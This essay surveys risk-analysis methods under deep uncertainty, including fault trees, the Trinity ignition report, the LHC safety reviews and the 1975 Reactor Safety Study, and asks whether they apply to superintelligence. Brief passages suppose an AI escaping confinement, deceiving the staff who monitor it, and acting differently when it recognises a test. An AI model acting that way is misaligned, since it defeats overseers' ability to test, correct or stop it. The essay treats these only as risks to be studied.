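# Risk analysis under deep uncertainty: can established tools be adapted to superintelligence?

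## Risk, deep uncertainty and the standard tools

Risk analysis is the study of how likely harmful events are, how much damage they would do, and which precautions are worth taking. Engineers developed its main methods for missiles, spacecraft and nuclear reactors, whose parts they could list and test. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day surpass people in every field and cause a catastrophe as severe as human extinction. Governments and developers have to decide how to respond to that possibility before anyone can test such a system, because the test would itself be the dangerous event.

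Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, define an artificial superintelligence as an AI "significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects". No such AI exists. The phrase "in all respects" excludes systems that outperform humans only at particular tasks. Computers have long been better than people at multiplication, for example, but humans have remained in control of the planet.

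Barrett and Baum (2017) also describe the timing problem as a race in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*. They argue that society must have working safety measures before it has a superintelligence, or a catastrophe will follow. Estimating the risk therefore requires knowing when each will arrive, and nobody knows either date. The drawbacks of the available policies are all easier to see than their benefits. Regulation could hold back harmless research and would probably not bind every country. Covert action against dangerous projects could drive them into hiding. Safety research is cheaper than a general ban, but it may finish too late.

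### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between risk, where people can measure the chances, and uncertainty, where they cannot. A fire insurer faces risk in this sense. It does not know which houses will burn, but it can estimate from past claims roughly how many in ten thousand will. Uncertainty arises when a situation is "in a high degree unique", so nobody can assemble a group of similar cases to estimate from.

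Knight observed that people facing a unique situation still turn their opinion into a fraction, so many successes in so many trials, and then treat it like any other probability. He thought it makes no practical difference to a single isolated decision whether the odds are measurable. But he doubted that a sensible person treats many decisions as isolated, since gains and losses partly cancel out over a lifetime. His one exception was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. A decision that risks human extinction falls under that exception, because there would be no later decisions to make up the loss.

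Policy analysts now use a broader term. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research organisation RAND, define deep uncertainty as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of how the main forces at work relate to each other;
- the probabilities of the key variables in that model;
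- the value of the possible outcomes.

Superintelligence meets every condition for deep uncertainty. Researchers disagree about whether an AI could improve itself step by step until it became superintelligent, and about what it would then do. Barrett and Baum report that some expect a sufficiently intelligent mind to become cooperative on its own, while others expect catastrophe unless designers make a dedicated effort to prevent it. Because researchers disagree about the model, they also disagree about the probabilities. Values are disputed too. Published estimates of the value of preventing human extinction range from $600 trillion to infinity, according to Barrett and Baum, who add that the interests of a sentient superintelligence might also have to count.

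Within a given model, it helps to separate two ways of being wrong. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of a number in the model, such as how often a certain pump fails. Structural uncertainty means not knowing whether the model has the right parts and the right connections. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, divides the structural kind further. The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009) distinguishes "model uncertainty", where experts have several defensible ways to represent part of a plant, from "completeness uncertainty", where something is missing from the model altogether. (A PRA is a probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering practice of breaking an accident into steps, giving each a probability and combining them.)

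Analysts express uncertainty about a parameter as a range or a probability distribution. For uncertainty about a model, they change an assumption and see how much the result changes. If they know the analysis leaves something out, they can often calculate an upper limit on its contribution to the risk. They cannot do this for a failure nobody has thought of, so the NRC guards against such failures with several independent layers of defence, generous safety margins, and monitoring of the plant in operation.

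### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted outcome, which engineers call the top event, back to its possible causes. Below the top event, the analyst writes the events and conditions that could bring it about, then the causes of each of those, until the causes are simple enough to estimate. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means all the causes beneath it must occur together, and an OR gate means any one is enough. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, traces such methods to American aerospace and missile programmes of the early 1960s.

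For example, suppose that the top event needs A and at least one of B and C. The probability of A is 0.5, of B 0.2 and of C 0.1, and the three are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the chances of the others. For the OR gate, the chance that neither B nor C occurs is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. The AND gate multiplies this by the probability of A, so the probability of the top event is 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14.

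With the tree in place, an analyst can change one item at a time and recalculate.

| Change to the example | Probability of the top event |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| A falls from 0.5 to 0.25 | 0.07 |
| A safeguard removes B | 0.05 |
| A safeguard removes C | 0.10 |
| The analyst finds a further cause, D (0.3), under the OR gate | 0.25 |
| A turns out to occur whenever B or C does | 0.28 |

The three rows after the first show ordinary risk management. Removing B reduces the risk more than removing C or halving A. The last two rows show structural errors. In both, the original figures for A, B and C were correct, but the answer was too low, by nearly half in one case and exactly half in the other.

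An event tree runs in the opposite direction, starting from one event and branching forward at each point where something can succeed or fail. In an invented example, a reactor loses its coolant. Emergency cooling works 99 times out of 100, and when it fails, the containment building holds nine times out of ten. The probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand for each loss of coolant. The University of Idaho's textbook chapter *Event trees* recommends the method above all for accidents that several safeguards are meant to stop. Analysts first applied both kinds of tree on a large scale in the US reactor study of 1975.

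Event trees can also represent ignorance about dates or facts. Barrett and Baum sketch one with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a decisive breakthrough in AI might occur, and another with two branches for whether superintelligence is possible at all. These branches are easy to draw, but the analyst must then assign a probability to each.

### Monte Carlo simulation and expected value

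Analysts rarely rely on a single figure for each input. In a Monte Carlo simulation, they give every input a range or distribution, and a computer runs the model thousands of times, drawing new random values each time, to produce a spread of results. If A in the example lies between 0.3 and 0.7, B between 0.1 and 0.3, and C between 0.05 and 0.15, the top event's probability can range from about 0.04 to about 0.28. When two events in the tree depend on the same uncertain failure rate, the NRC warns analysts to account for the link, because an error in that rate shifts both events' probabilities together.

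This kind of simulation covers only parameter uncertainty. If the tree lacks cause D, a million runs will lack it too, and the spread of results will be too narrow.

Probabilities can guide choices through expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the top event in the example would cost 1,000 units, the expected loss is 0.14 × 1,000 = 140. A measure that halves the probability of A reduces the expected loss to 70, so by this standard it is worth buying at any price below the 70 it saves.

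*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) lists what a decision-maker must already have to calculate expected value: every action worth considering, every contingency that matters, the consequence of each action in each contingency, a probability for each contingency and a value for each consequence. A roulette player has all of this before the wheel turns. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, there is a further problem, because any measure that lowers its probability at all is worth any finite cost, and expected value no longer helps to choose between a good measure and a poor one. Barrett and Baum suggest using cost-effectiveness analysis instead, which fixes the goal (no catastrophe) and looks for the cheapest way to approach it. This removes the need to put a value on extinction, but it still requires an estimate of how much each measure lowers the risk.

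### What the tools need

In ordinary engineering, these methods require a complete list of the ways the system can fail, data on how often its parts fail, and failures that are either independent or related in known ways. All three are in doubt for superintelligence.

The first difficulty is listing the ways a system could fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can identify failure modes in advance. That works for a reactor, which has a bounded design and familiar components, but works badly for today's leading AI systems, which have general abilities, operate in open-ended settings and reach their outputs in ways that outsiders cannot readily inspect. A system more intelligent than its analysts should be harder still to assess, since it could find routes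 to harm that they had not imagined. Reactor regulators use monitoring to deal with unknown failures, but this remedy does not carry over easily either. Monitoring protects people only if they can act on what they observe, and the outcome that worries researchers most is loss of control, in which humans can no longer correct or stop the system.

Barrett and Baum say there will be no data for large portions of any such model. The usual substitute is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. Barrett and Baum recommend that AI researchers settle the steps in the model and that specialists in technological forecasting supply the quantities. They also want intermediate predictions that later events can confirm or refute, and they concede that expert forecasts about AI have a poor record.

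Professing complete ignorance does not solve the problem, because the result then depends on how many steps the analyst divides the process into. An analyst who knows nothing about a probability might treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average of 0.5. Two such steps under an AND gate, if independent, give a combined probability of 0.25. Dividing the same process into four such steps gives about 0.06.

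Dependence is the third weak point. A backup gives little protection if whatever disables the main system also disables the backup, which engineers call a common-cause failure. NASA's *Multi Purpose Habitat PRA Training* gives the example of two valves on parallel lines. Because they are alike in design, manufacture, workload and surroundings, they are more likely to fail together than their separate failure rates would imply. Engineers can look for evidence of this in the valves' operating records, but no such records exist for a superintelligence, and its intelligence is a plausible common cause. A system able to break out of a confined computer might, for the same reason, be able to deceive the staff who monitor it. Multiplying the probabilities of these two failures as though they were independent would understate the danger, and nobody can yet say by how much.

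### Two views of rough numbers

Supporters of quantification accept most of this but still want probabilities. Writing down a tree with probabilities forces people to state what they believe and lets others see which assumption the result depends on. According to Barrett and Baum, the structured thinking and the discussion between disciplines are often more valuable than the model's output. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that the methods have repeatedly uncovered design weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed. They also recount that early in the Apollo programme, NASA calculated an unacceptably low chance of returning astronauts safely from the Moon. Discouraged by the result, the agency largely abandoned quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. That history does not establish that a fault tree would have saved the shuttle,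 and all of this experience comes from machines with known parts. For AI, the case for quantification is partly that it is needed. Jackson and colleagues point out that without probabilities it is hard to compare catastrophic scenarios or decide which precautions should come first.

Critics answer that a number without data behind it gets more trust than it deserves. Readers remember the 0.14 and forget that somebody guessed the 0.5. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a "best guess" forecast may fail when something unexpected happens. Helgeson describes how this happens in planning for climate change. If the projections are overconfident, planners devise options only for the futures that look likely and never examine options that would have worked in other futures.

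The two camps are closer in practice than these statements suggest. Barrett and Baum published their own fault tree for superintelligence without probabilities, because so many of the parameters were highly uncertain and rigorous estimates would have needed much more research. Lempert and colleagues still calculate extensively, running hundreds to millions of scenarios to find policies that do reasonably well in most of them, an approach known as robust decision making. Both camps accept models, but they disagree about whether a single probability, based largely on judgement, should determine a decision.

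## Safety calculations for the first atomic bomb and the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists have at least twice had to rule out the destruction of the world before using a machine for the first time. One was the atomic bomb that the United States exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Another was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European laboratory CERN built near Geneva to smash protons together at nearly the speed of light. As with superintelligence, the physicists had no failure data and could not have learned from a first accident. They relied on theory for the bomb and mainly on astronomical observation for the collider.

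### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the danger that an atomic bomb could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the whole atmosphere (Wiescher and Langanke, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, 2024). Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei repel each other because they are positively charged. In a very hot gas, they can collide hard enough to fuse, which releases energy. Teller feared that the bomb would heat the surrounding air until some of its nitrogen fused, and that the energy released would heat the next layer of air and keep the reaction going.

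Such a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, mainly through radiation. Electrons in the hot gas emit X-rays when nuclei deflect them, and these X-rays carry energy away because air is transparent to them. The safety calculation therefore had to compare the gain from fusion with the loss from radiation at each temperature.

Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, estimated before the test that the bomb would produce neither the temperature nor the pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, the physicists could not call ignition impossible. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the calculation a year after the test in the classified report *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear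 Bombs* (1946), usually cited as LA-602.

Where measurements were lacking, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" deliberately overestimated the danger. It gave each nucleus a target area as large as its full physical size, although many collisions would not lead to fusion. It assumed every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, the usual unit of energy in nuclear physics), a figure that belongs to one especially energetic outcome. Its first comparison also assumed that all this energy stayed where the fusion released it.

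Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature they examined. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". It was large at low temperatures but fell as the air grew hotter, which they found "disquieting". The factor dropped to about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, according to the report as quoted in Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*.

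The margin of 1.6 is safer than it sounds because it applies at a temperature of 10 MeV, which is over 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946), writing for the public in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the air around a bomb at roughly a million degrees, about a hundred thousand times cooler. The heated region would also have to be large, because energetic particles escape from a small one before they can pass on their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that heating a large enough region would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. At that scale, hot electrons would also lose energy to the radiation travelling through the gas.

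The end of the report is more cautious than its summary. The three physicists conceded that some less simple kind of burning might sustain itself in the atmosphere, and that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the air worldwide. They wanted further work, citing "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". In terms the NRC later adopted for reactors, they had dealt well with parameter uncertainty but only partly with completeness uncertainty.

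Wiescher reports that a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, began measuring fusion reactions of this kind in 1952. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that nitrogen fuses less readily than LA-602 had assumed. The calculation had therefore erred on the safe side, but physicists confirmed this only seven years after the first explosion. In an October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi, Teller had already acknowledged that the risk had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

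### Compton's "three in a million"

LA-602 does not contain the best-known number in this story. In the summer of 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be the bomb project's scientific director, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who led the project's Chicago laboratory. Compton recalled in his memoirs that they had decided more experiments were necessary.

The figure of three in a million appeared in 1959, when the novelist Pearl S. Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. According to Buck, about three in a million was the highest chance of vaporising the Earth that Compton would accept. He said he would have stopped the project if the chance had proved higher, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less".

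In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in a letter warning that a nuclear explosion might still set off a runaway reaction. Bethe replied that no such probability had ever existed and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

On the historical question, Bethe's account is more convincing. Buck was writing fourteen years after Trinity and reporting a conversation. LA-602 gives a ratio between two rates of energy. Turning that ratio into a probability would require judging how likely the underlying theory is to be wrong by a given amount, which Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not attempt.

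Bethe's answer works less well as a general view of risk. A probability can describe the chance that physicists have misunderstood the laws of nature or overlooked a reaction, even though those laws either allow nitrogen to burn in this way or do not. Bethe himself had written in 1946 that any improved bomb would need a new, detailed review before its first test.

In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate a similar figure, the "Compton constant", which *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The paper calls the Compton story apocryphal and gives Compton's figure as less than 3 in 100,000, ten times the number Buck printed.

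### Castle Bravo

Nine years after Trinity, weapon designers at Los Alamos made the kind of mistake that LA-602 could not rule out. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (million tonnes of TNT equivalent), but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew.

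*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) treats the test as a failure of the model. The designers understood the physics, but they had left out the contribution of lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb that turned out to supply most of the energy. The predicted range of 4 to 8 megatons did not cover this structural uncertainty.

The Castle Bravo explosion was about two to four times as large as predicted. An error of that size in the energy gained from fusion would have exceeded LA-602's narrowest safety margin, a factor of 1.6, although no bomb could have heated the air to the temperature at which that margin applied. Pessimistic assumptions about known reactions protect only against errors in those reactions. Castle Bravo's designers were experts in a mature science and knew that the stakes were high, but they still missed a reaction.

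### The collider reviews and the cosmic-ray argument

Physicists and members of the public raised three fears about colliders. A collision might shift empty space into a lower energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A collision might also create a "strangelet", a clump of unfamiliar matter that converts ordinary nuclei into more of itself. Or it might create a small black hole that would grow inside the Earth.

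A calculation like the one in LA-602 would have required reliable theories of all three, which did not exist. The safety reviews relied instead on cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Earth from space. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) notes that some cosmic-ray collisions are more energetic than any the LHC can produce, and that the Earth, the Sun and much denser stars have survived them for billions of years.

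This argument does not depend on identifying the dangerous mechanism. Collisions at these energies had already occurred naturally many times, so if they destroyed planets, even in a way that no physicist had imagined, the Moon should be gone. Bethe had looked for similar evidence about the bomb. The centres of ordinary stars are at about 20 million degrees and contain the same elements as air and water, yet those elements burn extremely slowly. He treated this only as supplementary evidence because astronomers knew the temperatures inside stars from theory.

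The cosmic-ray argument needed several corrections before it held, one of them to account for the speed of the debris. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, the debris flies on at enormous speed and might pass harmlessly through a planet. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can be slow enough to stay. Dar, De Rújula and colleagues made this correction for strangelets in a 1999 analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States, by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced there, newly forming stars would absorb them, and the stars would explode. They calculated from the observed rate of exploding stars that the risk was below two in a billion for each year of operation.

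Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed another gap in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival cannot show whether such disasters are impossible or just haven't happened here yet. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk at no more than one in a trillion per year. By then, as Ord and colleagues stress, the RHIC had been running for five years on the basis of the flawed argument.

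Black holes became the main concern for the LHC. CERN's 2003 review had dismissed them because theory predicts that such small black holes evaporate almost at once, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. No one had observed that process. The 2008 review relied instead on work by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who built three lines of defence:

- several different theories imply that the black holes would evaporate;
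- if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would then have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays create, with no harm done;
- if they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, they would either take longer than the natural lifetime of the Earth to consume it, or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

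The last of these is based on observation, but it still requires theory to calculate how many black holes cosmic rays would create and whether a dense star would stop them. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". The official review went further and found "no conceivable danger", a step that *The Black Hole Case* criticises. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

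### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues question what such small numbers mean. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. To find the probability of catastrophe itself, one has to add the risk that remains if the argument is unsound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the formula is:

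P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and the risk if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first product is just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report's figure had been Mangano's 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million.

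Bethe's claim that ignition is impossible fits the same formula. It sets P(X|A) at zero, which leaves the second product untouched.

Ord and colleagues offer some evidence for the one in a thousand chance of a flaw. One study of biomedical journals estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. Physicists may well be more careful, but the strangelet analysis had about 30 steps. If each had only a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

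They also divide the possible flaws into three kinds, because each calls for a different check. The calculation may contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric. The model may omit something important, as with Castle Bravo. Or the theory behind the model may be inadequate. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, without knowing that radioactivity heats it from within.

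The least supported number in the formula is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. There are no statistics for it, and the result depends heavily on it. The table holds the report's figure constant at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Assumed risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
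| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

One fair objection is that the formula replaces a calculated number with a guess. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what value to use for the risk given a flaw, so they ask how low it would have to be. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of 1,000 lives from running the LHC. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the overall risk must then stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is one in ten thousand, the risk given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent. They argue that anyone who wants to start the machine should give some reason to believe the figure is that low.

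The historical cases suggest that a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider argument, the estimated upper limit on the risk fell. When physicists measured the fusion of nitrogen, they found that LA-602 had overstated the danger. If authors exaggerate each known danger, their errors will often overstate the risk. But this does not account for a reaction they have missed, and Castle Bravo shows that a missed reaction can matter. P(X|not A) therefore depends on what kind of flaw is likely, which is a judgement about the particular case.

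Others have worried that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects a pencil to the end of the world, so holding on to it is just as likely to cause disaster as letting go. They also apply the formula to their own paper and find that, even if there were a 90 per cent chance that their method is mistaken, the example's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

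The formula is therefore a poor tool for estimating the probability of catastrophe, but it is useful for deciding where to spend effort. Once possible flaws in an argument account for most of the estimated risk, making that argument more precise achieves little, and adding a second argument helps much more. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both will be flawed in only one in a million cases. If the chance of catastrophe in those cases is one in a thousand, flaws add only one in a billion to the total risk. The three defences against black holes work in this way, as long as no shared mistake, the equivalent of a common-cause failure, undermines them all.

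### Applying this to superintelligence

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare energy gains and losses because they knew from nuclear physics which quantities mattered and how each varied with temperature. There is no comparable theory for predicting whether an AI of a given ability will stay under human control. A superintelligence might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that does not arise with nitrogen.

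Cosmic rays have caused collisions like those in the Large Hadron Collider for billions of years, but no superintelligence has ever existed on Earth, so humanity's survival so far is no evidence about what one would do.

Without these supports, nobody could defend a one in a thousand chance of a flaw in an argument about superintelligence. Suppose instead that an analyst calculates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and that the argument has a one in two chance of being seriously flawed. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 5 percentage points to the overall risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes between 0 and 50, so the overall risk lies between 5 and 55 per cent. Here a flaw could mean that the true risk is either lower or higher than the calculated one, whereas a flaw in the collider argument could almost only raise the estimate, because it was already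 close to zero.

*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)* still defends the use of rough figures. It argues that risk managers often have to derive probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the choices. It adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the case for precaution does not depend on multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss. A range of 5 to 55 per cent supports that point, since even its lower end is far above any risk the collider physicists would have accepted. But the lower end comes entirely from the analyst's 10 per cent estimate, and in this example the argument behind that estimate has an even chance of being unsound.

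## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study

Engineers can test a reactor's pumps, valves and pipes one at a time, so they have more evidence than the physicists had before Trinity. In the early 1970s, however, they had almost no record of the most important accident, a core melt, in which the uranium fuel overheats until it melts and may then release large amounts of radioactivity. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400, covered the two types of water-cooled reactor in commercial use in the United States. These reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. The study calculated the chance of a core melt anyway, by combining fault trees and event trees for a whole plant.

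### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted probabilities

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power and also regulated it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over as regulator in 1975. The AEC already had an estimate of how bad an accident could be, which Brookhaven National Laboratory had produced in 1957 as the report WASH-740. Congress had asked for the estimate while considering a law on compensation for the public. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, by the NRC's historian, Wellock (2021), gives the worst case as 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. After polling experts, the AEC put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

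Opponents of nuclear power often cited WASH-740, and in 1964 a congressional committee asked the AEC to update it. The worst case rose to about 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown larger. The AEC also sought two estimates of the probability of a major accident. A contractor with very little operating data could say only that one would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The second estimate, which mixed judgement with failure data, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. AEC staff considered both estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

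In 1966 experts realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the containment building, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had counted on to hold in the radioactivity from any accident. From then on, the AEC had to argue that a disaster was improbable, but the available estimates were poor. General Electric put the chance that a reactor would need to shut down and fail to at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this "nonsense". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

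By 1971 a senator was demanding the unpublished update to WASH-740, a federal court had ordered the AEC to consider more hazards in its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted evidence for the claim that the worst accidents were not credible. Some AEC leaders hoped that a study with probabilities would reassure the public and end the concern over WASH-740. Hanauer supported the study but asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

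### How the team built its estimate

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day. It took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. They worked in five steps:

1. They listed the initiating events. One group consisted of losses of coolant, such as a burst pipe. The other consisted of "transients", disturbances such as a power cut that require the reactor to shut down. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after a shutdown, so cooling has to continue.
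2. They drew an event tree for each initiating event, with a branch for each safety system.
3. They drew a fault tree for each safety system. Nobody had statistics on the failure of whole emergency cooling systems, but there were records for pumps, valves and pipes.
4. They put failure rates into the fault trees, including rates for mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. Where nuclear records were too thin, they used data from other industries or the judgement of engineers.
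5. They estimated how much radioactivity each kind of core melt would release, and calculated the harm for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and exposed population.

In the sequence that General Electric had thought practically impossible, a transient requires a boiling-water reactor to shut down, but the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, fail to enter the core. Some reactors had an automatic device that slowed the chain reaction in this case by switching off the pumps that drive water through the core. According to the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), the device cut the calculated chance of a core melt in this sequence by a factor of ten.

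The table shows the calculation for this sequence, using figures from that review. It assumes six serious transients a year and, pessimistically, that without the device every failed shutdown would melt the core.

| Step | With the study's failure rate | With a rate based on a German reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Transients per reactor-year | 6 | 6 |
| Chance that shutdown fails when needed | about 1 in 75,000 | about 1 in 17,000 |
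| Failed shutdowns | 1 in 12,500 reactor-years | 1 in 2,800 reactor-years |
| Core melts, with the pump device | 1 in 125,000 reactor-years | 1 in 28,000 reactor-years |

The German rate came from a single test in which operators found a shutdown system not working, the only such case in 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. NRC staff assumed that monthly testing would leave a failed system undiscovered for two weeks on average, so they multiplied 1/659 by 2/52, which gives about 1 in 17,000. Counting this one foreign event raised the estimated probability of the sequence by a factor of four to five.

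### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

Rasmussen's team added up the accident sequences and estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years. They gave an uncertainty factor of five in each direction, so the true figure could lie between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 100,000. The estimate surprised them. In May 1973, before doing much fault-tree work, Rasmussen had won approval for the full study with a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The 1974 draft put the chance of any core melt at 1 in 17,000. As Wellock explains, regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe, but most of the calculated risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

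The executive summary gave readers a much more comforting impression. Its main argument was that few core melts would kill anyone quickly.

| Outcome | Chance per reactor per year | Share of core melts |
|---|---|---|
| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | all |
| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 150 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 5,000 |

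The team estimated a one in a million chance per year of an accident with 1,000 early deaths across the 100 reactors it expected by about 1980. The summary noted that a meteor was equally likely to kill 1,000 people in an American population centre. It also compared a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident, one in 5 billion, with the one in 4,000 chance of dying in a motor vehicle accident.

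These comparisons had two weaknesses. The figure for motor vehicle deaths came from a count of tens of thousands of actual deaths a year, while the reactor figure came from a model of accidents that had never happened. The comparisons also left out delayed deaths. The Reactor Safety Study estimated later in its summary that an accident with a one in a million chance per reactor per year would cause 170 cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. A core melt also sounds less remote when the same probability is applied to the whole fleet. With 100 reactors, it implies a one in 200 chance each year, or about 14 per cent over 30 years.

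### The Lewis review

In 1977 the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. They concluded a year later that the method was "sound" and that the NRC should use it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

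The reviewers traced the false precision to several sources. The team had derived some probability distributions from only a few data points. It had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without widening the range to allow for differences between plants. The reviewers also found many of the calculations almost impossible to follow, which had kept other experts from checking them properly. They called the executive summary a poor description of the report.

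Lewis and colleagues thought that the study had probably overstated the risk in some ways and might have understated it in others. The team had probably given operators too little credit for improvising their way out of trouble, and it had sometimes kept the cautious assumptions that regulators use. But it might also have missed some accident sequences. The reviewers wrote that no fault tree can be complete in the mathematical sense, so analysts have to show that what they left out adds little to the risk. Some reviewers thought that missing sequences would at worst multiply the risk by a small factor, while others worried that an important one might still turn up. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could establish with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience. That experience was 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which at 95 per cent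 confidence rules out only rates above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year.

In January 1979 the NRC disavowed the study's executive summary. The NRC's own history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), describes the disavowal as a public humiliation.

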